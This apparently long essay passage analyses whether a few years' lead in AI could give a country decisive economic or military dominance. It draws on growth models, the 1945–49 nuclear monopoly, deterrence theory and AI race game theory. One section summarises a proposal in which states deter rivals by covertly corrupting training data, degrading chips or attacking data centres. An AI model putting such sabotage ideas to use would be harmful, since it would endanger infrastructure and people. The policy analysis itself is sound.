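Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that blocking diffusion would take much less effort than Davidson thought. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, a follower's copies will be obsolete by the time they are finished. Spying would also get harder once AI workers had replaced the human researchers whom a foreign agency could recruit. He thought a country with a head start of years, or maybe only months, could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked or blockaded it.

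Davidson answered that AI which speeds up design should also speed up copying. Kokotajlo had been assuming that followers would have only human engineers, while Davidson had been assuming they would have AI a few months old. Davidson then accepted that followers six months behind might be too slow to copy the leader during an explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027. But progress in software must level off eventually, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's while most of the new industry was still unbuilt. A company such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the follower. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have so much industry by then that waiting would not help.

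The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast factories and robots can multiply, and Davidson has the better case unless they can double within a few months. If doubling takes a year, a six-month head start makes a country's industrial base about 1.4 times larger, and a rival that began with a much larger base could still be ahead.

A lead of this kind might also be temporary, because growth must stop when technology reaches its limits, and followers would then catch up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so Davidson suggested that a leader could make its advantage permanent by taking most of the solar system's energy and materials first, though a three-year lead would fall far short of allowing this.

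### RAND's two-bloc model

Sytsma wanted to know when a temporary head start turns into what he calls a decisive economic advantage. He means a situation in which the economy's own feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage, so that nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. His model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks four gaps between them:

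- Δx, the gap in technology, or how productive each unit of human or AI labour is
- Δz, the gap in deployment, or how much AI labour the economy uses
- Δh, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and energy
- Δκ, the gap in other capital per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The income gap is Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), where α is capital's share of income, about 0.3. If investment responds quickly, capital follows productivity and the equation becomes Δy = Δx + Δz.

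Once the head start is over, the first three gaps change at these rates:

- technology: λxΔx + βΔz
- deployment: λzΔz + ρΔx
- hardware: λhΔh + μΔy

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the gap fades, for example because the follower copies the leader, and at −0.14 it halves every five years. A positive value means that having a lead helps the leader extend it. The other letters describe how the gaps affect each other. β is how much a country improves its AI by using it, ρ is how much a country's use of AI grows when its AI improves, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. If Δz exceeds Δh, the leader lacks the hardware to use as much AI as it wants. Another term, τ, then limits deployment, and Δh replaces Δz in the first equation because a country learns only from the AI it is running.

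A lead can grow even if every λ is negative. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and deployment has settled at the level where its two terms cancel out, so that Δz equals ρΔx divided by −λz. Putting this into the first equation shows that technology gains βρ/(−λz) for each unit of the existing gap and loses −λx. The gap therefore grows when

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. Wide use of AI improves it, and the improvement leads to wider use, faster than the follower can catch up. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, similar steps give

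βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this case, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. The hardware shortage then protects the lead, because the poorer follower can't afford the hardware it needs to catch up.

Sytsma described several illustrative scenarios, and it is easy to check three of them against the two conditions.

| Scenario | Hardware plentiful: βρ and λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ and λx(λh + μ) |
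|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead fades | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, lead fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, lead grows |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI stops improving much and followers copy it quickly, so the lead disappears however much hardware is available. In the stable gap scenario, the gap takes about 32 years to halve if hardware is scarce, but grows if hardware is plentiful. Chip controls would push toward growth, because they widen the hardware gap and so give the leader more room to widen the deployment gap. In the flywheel scenario, the lead grows in both cases, and the logarithmic gap eventually doubles about once a year when hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years when it is scarce.

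The second condition also shows how much a country would have to invest. Sytsma scaled μ to match the share of output spent on AI infrastructure, from 0.3%, roughly the level of global cloud spending in 2025, to 10%, which he compared to wartime mobilisation. With the fading rates of the stable gap scenario, the hardware loop needs about 2% of output even if learning from use (β) is at the top of his range, and about 3.5% if it is half as strong. Either way, the loop needs much more than the 2025 level of spending but far less than wartime mobilisation.

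This part of the model is probably the most useful for judging Amodei's claim, because it shows that a country could lose its lead in AI models, as America nearly did when DeepSeek released its own, and still pull away through hardware and adoption. Sytsma makes this point in a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, and adds that China might have an advantage that does not depend on having the best models, because it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale.

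### What the simulations can and cannot show

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly.

The lead eventually faded in about 20% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. With fast investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 45.8% of runs after a 3-month head start and in 62.0% after a 24-month one. With slow investment, the figures were 38.8% and 58.4%. In the remaining runs, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

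A hundredfold gap in 20 years is extreme. From a level start, it requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, 1,942 (96%) included what Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, meaning that λx was positive. The hardware loop produced 80 of the others. The pure flywheel produced only 2, because a leader that deploys AI quickly tends to run short of hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

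These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a decisive economic advantage is, because they depend mostly on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive, which means that a technology gap reinforces itself. In every such run the lead grows, whatever the other values are. A range from −0.30 to 0.10 would have been just as hard to rule out, but only a quarter of its draws would have been positive.

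About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) ended in a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and 82 of them (5%) ended in one. Someone who sees a 20% chance that technology gaps will be self-reinforcing, and accepts the rest of Sytsma's ranges, should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, not 50% or 60%.

The evidence is also stronger for the negative end of the range than for the positive end. The negative end is based on a standard estimate that technical knowledge loses about 15% of its value each year. Sytsma had no historical precedent for the positive end, so he calculated it from estimates of AI progress. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast, adding three times the current rate.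 He also assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after the follower copies the leader. That gives 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

This step is flawed because 0.53 is the speed at which a leader pulls away while it alone has automated AI research, but in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster and faster for as long as the simulation lasts. If the follower automated its own research three years after the leader, three years at 0.53 would leave the leader about five times ahead in technology, and the leader would no longer have this particular advantage. Its lead would be very large but would not necessarily keep growing.

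A 24-month head start in Sytsma's model means that for 24 months the leader gains ground in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model, at rates that he also chose at random. It does not mean that the follower is 24 months behind. At the highest rate, the leader would be about seven times ahead in each by the end of the 24 months. His results do not include a row for Amodei's scenario, in which the rival is three years behind.

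Sytsma also let the follower try to restrain the leader once the leader was five times as rich. The more forceful of his two policies, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and limits its hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5% of the runs with one. The milder policy, which limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI, prevented that gap in 19.3% and 0.8% of these runs, respectively. Applying a policy earlier helped more than making it stronger, and strong denial applied early prevented the gap in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion.

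The contrast between 92.8% and 11.5% partly reflects how Sytsma defined the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, it falls only to 0.24 and the gap still reinforces itself, so the policy can stop an explosion only if it was very weak to begin with. A more drastic measure, such as destroying data centres, might work better. The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs. It is also unclear how a follower would impose such a policy, since denial resembles American chip controls in reverse and the follower usually has fewer chips to withhold.

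Sytsma acknowledges most of his model's limits. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that AI works reliably and stays under its owners' control, and that the parameters never change. It leaves out alliances, third countries and most trade. It also seems plausible that followers would catch up faster as the gap widened, because they would have more to copy. In that case, he notes, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing forever. The model measures income, and Sytsma does not claim that a much richer country could dominate a poorer one. He says that whether income becomes military or political power depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices.

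### Would growth explode at all?

Davidson and Sytsma both assume that AI can eventually do all the work people do. Many economists think the last few tasks left to people will hold back everything else, much as building and testing would hold back a weapons programme if AI did all the thinking. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

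(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. The two economists put all the work that people do at computers at a third of the economy. If AI took over all of that work, output would rise by only 18% at their preferred σ of 0.3, but it would more than triple at a σ of 0.75.

Amodei's geniuses work through computers, so on these assumptions 100 million of them would make their owner less than a fifth richer until they found a way to automate physical work or made discoveries that raised productivity elsewhere. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxed the assumption of perfect substitution and found that a decisive economic advantage could still occur. But he considered only cases with σ above 1, in which enough AI can make up for any shortage of people, so his check does not answer the weak-links argument.

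Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which AI gradually automates both production and research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Even this growth explosion is gradual. On the faster path, income per person in 2040 is 2.4 times what the old trend would have produced. The leader would then be only about 30% richer than a country three years behind on the same path.

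The history of computing is the best evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. American growth stayed at about 2% a year over that period. But those computers still needed people to decide what to do with them, and AI that can make such decisions removes a weak link that faster chips left in place.

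Critics of the weak-links forecasts mostly accept the mechanism but dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which several research sectors help each other and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as automation advanced fast enough.

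An explosion inside AI research could come well before one in the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies have some feedback, and it reserves "intelligence explosion" for the case where AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time, a stricter definition than Sytsma's. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close. If AI did all the research, returns stayed at estimated levels and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

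It is less certain that this pace would last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI would have to keep becoming more capable, so that it can take over the tasks that still need people, and keep needing less computing power to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. These efficiency gains play the same role as population growth in ordinary economic models. If doubling total research effort less than doubles either capability or efficiency, the one that falls short eventually slows overall progress.

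If software improved ten times as fast as it does now, the leader's software would be about 10,000 times as efficient as that of a follower eight months behind. But if the weak-links argument is right, the leader would have less than twice the follower's income, because it would have much better AI but roughly the same number of factories.

Professional opinion is closer to Jones than to Davidson. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every group's median forecast was that the US economy would grow about 2.5% a year. Even when asked to suppose that AI would outdo people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the 69 economists gave a median growth forecast of only 3.5% for 2050. Their 80% range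 for growth in that scenario ran from 1% to 7%, and they gave the scenario a 14% chance.

A leader whose economy grew 3.5% a year for 20 years while its rival's grew 2.5% would gain only 21% on it. If the leader grew 7% a year, the ratio of its economy to the rival's would increase 2.4-fold. Both gains are far smaller than Sytsma's hundredfold gap. The economists pointed to slow adoption, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. The last reason is rather weak, because no earlier technology could do most human work. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI will therefore not settle the argument until it raises economic output.

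Weak links may limit a leader's economic growth without limiting the damage it can do, because a country needs nearly every link in the chain to become much richer, while an attacker needs to damage only one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software and helps someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A leader with an economy 30% larger than its rival's could therefore have a far greater advantage in sabotage, and neither growth model would show it.

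## The comparison with nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can fall far behind economically and still be able to destroy its rival's cities. Growth models leave this out, and so did Amodei when he compared AI to nuclear weapons in June 2026. He wrote that AI "resets the whole game board" and that all future geopolitical strategy must form around it, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He was arguing against people who see AI as one more technology for America to export.

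The comparison can support two nearly opposite conclusions. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, presumably the kind of lead Amodei has in mind. Since then, nuclear weapons have often protected weak countries from strong ones. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it stop the North Korean nuclear programme. If AI turns out to be like the bomb after 1949, a follower only needs enough of it to deter an attack, and the size of the leader's advantage hardly matters.

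### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American nuclear monopoly began in July 1945 and ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. It lasted a year longer than the three-year lead Amodei describes, and the Soviet Union had no bombs during that time, whereas the rival in Amodei's scenario has older AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to those four years but admits that the analogy is imperfect. If a lead of this length in a revolutionary weapon were enough to dominate a rival, the United States should have been able to dominate the Soviet Union.

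It could not, partly because it had so few bombs. The political scientist Paul Avey gives these figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*:

| Year | American atomic bombs | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. But plutonium was scarce, and for a time technical problems seemed likely to partly close the Hanford plant that produced it. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), a witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947. The stockpile had grown to 299 by the summer of 1950, according to The Past's *The ultimate arms race*, but the US monopoly had ended nearly a year earlier.

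The bombs were also hard to deliver. From 1946 until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack when he took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, and no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, or about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

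The Soviet Union, meanwhile, could threaten continental Europe, which the United States cared about. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster only ten in March 1949 to meet an attack. American officials estimated that the Red Army could overrun the continent in about six months, and some thought it would need only two. Their war plans therefore began with a retreat. Bombers would then attack Soviet industry while the United States raised an army large enough to return. The air plan eventually called for up to 292 atomic bombs, and planners expected it to kill about 2.7 million people. The Soviet Union had recently won the war against Germany despite losing about ten times as many.

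Amodei's AI workforce would not have the stockpile problem in the same form, because a company can start millions of copies of a finished model as soon as it has the chips. But the weapons the AI designed would still have that problem. The leading country might have a new missile after one year and still own only nine after two. The nuclear monopoly is therefore better evidence about the hardware an AI lead might produce than about the AI itself.

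### What the monopoly won

The United States got some of what it wanted. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945 but dropped the request when Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date in 1946 but left within about two months, after Iran had sought American support. Soviet leaders pressed Turkey for control of the Turkish Straits, then gave up. But the American nuclear monopoly did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state.

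Avey argues that the bomb affected how the Soviet Union carried out the blockade, though it did not prevent it. Soviet leaders began with minor harassment, chose an isolated city and made no preparations for a wider war. They let much trade into the western sectors continue. They also left the Western airlift mostly alone, though jamming its radars would have seriously harmed it without violence. Once the airlift succeeded, they accepted defeat and lifted the blockade.

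Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they decided what to do about Berlin. They had other reasons for caution, including a ruined country and an American economy nearly three times as large as their own. The nuclear monopoly probably made them more careful, but it did not let the United States dictate terms.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and said he prayed he would never have to use them again. Ferguson credits his administration with striking self-restraint and sees far less of it in Washington today. But the United States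 had only a few dozen bombs, and it expected to lose Western Europe in the war that a first strike would have started. Its arsenal became large only as the monopoly was ending, so it is hard to tell how far it held back out of restraint and how far out of weakness. A country that led in AI might behave differently if its weapons were easier to use.

The Soviet Union caught up by spying and by spending heavily. Several physicists who worked on the bomb warned in June 1945 that its secrets would get out, and Soviet agents had already been collecting them during the war. Stalin could spare little for a Soviet bomb until Germany was defeated. After Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme, despite a struggling economy, and told his scientists that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us". A country that leads in AI should expect a similar response, since its rival will spend more once it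 believes its survival is at stake.

After the 1949 test, Stalin remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or a year and a half later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union.

### Whether nuclear superiority wins disputes

Berlin is only one case. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They argue that such threats work best when a state can seize what it wants, or can carry out its threat with little damage to its own interests. A nuclear weapon is useless for seizing a province intact, and using one would badly damage the user's own interests.

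Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He examined 52 cases from crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, counting each side of each pair separately. States with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to get what they wanted. Kroenig argues that this is because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to back down first.

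These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands for change, while Kroenig also counted states that succeeded by standing firm. A larger arsenal could help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything from others. Kroenig's sample is also small, and the same few countries appear in it repeatedly, so it is hard to separate the effect of nuclear superiority from other advantages the United States had.

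Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation suggests that a large lead in AI might be more useful for coercion than the nuclear monopoly was, at least against a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Drones can help an army seize territory without destroying it, and a cyberattack may have few bad consequences for the attacker.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

The American government owned every American atomic bomb, but private companies own the leading American AI models and sell access to them. A president therefore might not be able to use or withhold AI the way Truman could with the bomb.

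AI is also useful for far more than war. Ferguson points out that the first atomic bomb came little more than five years after physicists explained fission, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. There are now about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 reactors in operation. Nuclear weapons made the countries that own them safer or more feared, but not much richer. If AI makes the leading country richer, its lead could help pay for the next generation of AI and weapons, as it does in Sytsma's model.

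A follower can copy AI more easily than a bomb. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare AI chips to uranium, the scarce physical input that governments can track. Even without theft, AI leads may be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted 49 months. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, its 2026 model with a remarkable ability to find software flaws, within 6 to 18 months.

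On the other hand, a follower can stop improving its nuclear weapons sooner than its AI. Cities are about as easy to destroy now as in 1949, so a modest arsenal of old bombs still deters an attack if some can get through. The Soviet test showed that the monopoly was over, but AI improves continuously, so no single test will show that a follower has enough of it to be safe. This is probably the best reason to think that AI might matter more than nuclear weapons did, as Amodei suggests. But it applies only to defences that depend on AI, and the leader would also have to defeat a follower's nuclear weapons if it had them.

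### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions under which superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The owner's military power would have to grow so fast that other states could not keep up. Superintelligence would also have to undermine existing deterrents, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who favour racing and examine what follows from them, without arguing that either will hold.

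Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction between "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue rivals in most ways but leaves their nuclear weapons usable, and a "strategic monopoly", which leaves rivals at its mercy. They suggest that AI might give a state a strategic monopoly by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by stopping missiles in flight.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A country usually protects this ability by putting some of its weapons where an enemy can't easily find them, such as on submarines or mobile trucks. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of the country's weapons at about the same time.

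Suppose a follower has 100 hidden weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the leader has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others, and a hidden fault in it could cause the leader to miss all of them. The leader's confidence would depend mainly on whether the sensor works, and it could never test a complete attack on a real enemy.

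This is one of Fearon's main reasons for doubt. A successful first strike would require thousands of steps to go right, involving sensors, missiles, communications and people, and he can't see how even very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. More intelligence would improve a simulation, but nobody would know whether it was accurate. The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys and moving its weapons at random. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining so many sensor readings may be beyond any computer.

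The defender has other options too. Fearon credits a colleague with suggesting that America, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of ships that hunt submarines at sea. A desperate state could hide weapons on the seabed or inside the enemy's own territory. These measures would be dangerous, but they would not require good AI.

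Missile defence has a similar problem, since it must stop nearly every missile. The attacker can send more missiles, add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also attack without missiles. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle in a small nuclear device when criminals smuggle in huge volumes of drugs. AI might get better at catching smugglers, but it would have to catch every device.

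An attack on the enemy's command system seems the most plausible of these routes for a country whose main advantage is in AI. It would need few new factories, and AI workers are better suited to hacking than to most other tasks. If the enemy's leaders could not send a launch order, their missiles might not be launched. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks much more rigorously than they do now, and can send orders using codes printed on paper. He also thinks the disruption would be temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back, and destroying the weapons would again require finding the submarines.

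Fearon's case is strong, but it relies on the follower having time to respond. The follower can change its rules about codes and network connections within months, but new submarines take many years. If the leader secretly developed a way to track submarines and had already deployed the necessary sensors and weapons, the follower might not learn of the danger in time. But even a leader three years ahead would have to build all this equipment, possibly across several oceans, and the follower might notice. The leader has the harder job because it must find nearly every weapon, while the follower has to preserve only a few.

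The follower might also respond in ways that make everyone less safe. A government that fears losing contact with its forces could let local commanders launch without an order, or prepare to launch at the first warning. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would find the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side thinks the other may be about to strike. AI could make such a crisis worse even if a first strike would fail.

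Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to accept the greater risk of nuclear war may win. A government will accept an enormous risk to avoid conquest, but much less to keep a distant island. An AI leader might therefore win disputes over borderlands, shipping lanes or allies while the follower's homeland remained safe from invasion. That would be a large military advantage, but it would fall well short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

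### Attacking the leader before its AI is ready

If a follower expected the leader's AI to make retaliation impossible, its best chance to act would be while retaliation still worked. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing therefore undermines itself, because the more decisive the first superintelligence would be, the more reason a rival has to stop it. They add that Amodei's goal of "robust military superiority" for democracies gives China and Russia grounds for concern.

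They consider three ways in which a leader might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the leader would have less reason to hurry. The leader might keep its project secret, but the people, electricity and chips involved would make that difficult. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety. Spying may let the follower keep up by stealing the leader's models, but if it fails, the follower may see an attack as its only option.

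Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger could produce a kind of stability, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think no great power would allow another to approach a monopoly on superintelligence, and that each can prevent it fairly easily. A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then corrupt training data or cause chips to fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly for no apparent reason. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of data centres. Missile strikes would be one of the last options, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary.

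Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a leader could not easily protect itself. Data centres above ground have no reliable defence against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. In their view, no state would make an open bid for dominance, because each would know that its rivals could wreck its project. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to be clear about what they would attack, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services.

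The historical record gives only partial support. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it. America now has nuclear weapons, so a missile strike on its data centres would be far riskier than any of these attacks. The leader's nuclear weapons protect its AI projects in the same way that the follower's protect the follower's territory, so hidden sabotage is much more likely than open attack.

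But hidden sabotage is a weak form of deterrence. The saboteur wants the leader to know that its project will fail, but not who caused the failure. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that attacks that are hard to trace are also hard to deter by threatening punishment. He also lists ways for a leader to make sabotage less attractive, such as spare facilities, better concealment and the threat of retaliation beyond the attacker's AI industry. If the leader resumed training elsewhere, the follower would have taken a large risk to delay it by only a few months.

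Mueller also questions whether China would want to stop American progress. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and then put them to use faster. Sabotage would then damage the research they hoped to obtain. They might also doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private laboratory. The leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts, because a government could start a war over a capability that was never going to work.

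Ferguson expects a different kind of pre-emption, in which China might try to control the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Instead of invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. American data centres would keep the chips they already have, but they could lose their supply of new ones. Within a year or two, that would hurt an AI leader that depends on growing compute. Ferguson thinks this crisis is closer than most experts assume.

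Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on AI races by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that players who think AI will be decisive find the case for a preventive attack persuasive. It is weaker evidence about real governments, because players do not risk their own cities and know that the game will soon end.

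Whether racing is worth this risk depends on what a state could gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game between two states. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. A state should therefore hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. It needs so little trust in its rival because even racing alone would gain it little.

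*Against racing to AGI* describes how supporters of racing see the same choice. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, even if the two states trust each other. The numbers are only illustrative, and the disagreement is over what a state would gain by racing alone. People who expect the winner to enjoy safe and lasting dominance will prefer this second game, while those who expect a preventive war, or think the winner might lose control of its AI, will prefer the first. Fearon's argument also supports the first, because a lone winner gains much less if its rivals keep a working nuclear deterrent.

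Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of the same collection as Fearon's, disagrees that a faster race must be more dangerous. She argues that the worst period may be the one before very advanced AI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has, and that a quicker and more open race would shorten that period. That may be right if both sides become more open, but a state that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to hide it. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

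An agreement to hold back would require each side to check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Amodei's country of geniuses fits their description better, since the same model in the same data centre could write software for a bank and design weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous model. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and the country behind in AI might suspect that the leading country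 knew how to fool it.

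## What past gaps in military technology did in battle

Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen describes a battle without nuclear weapons, the kind that even nuclear powers might fight over an island or an ally. Swordsmen of about 1440 and Marines of 1944 are roughly 500 years apart, so a three-year lead in AI would open a gap that wide only if military technology advanced about 170 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War instead, and put the gap there at 20 to 30 years. A three-year lead would open a 25-year gap if military technology advanced about eight times faster than normal.

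Amodei's argument may not need a 500-year gap in technology. Marines of 1944 would probably have beaten an 1844 army with muskets and cavalry almost as badly as one with swords, and opening a 100-year gap requires progress at only about 33 times the normal pace. A shorter lead would require faster progress to open the same gap.

The normal pace of progress also changes. Alach, who studies how armed forces evolve, compared successive generations of fighter aircraft, tanks and cruisers and found that new generations now take longer to arrive and improve less on the last. A year of ordinary progress is therefore probably worth less today than in the 1940s, and AI would have to speed progress up more to open the same gap.

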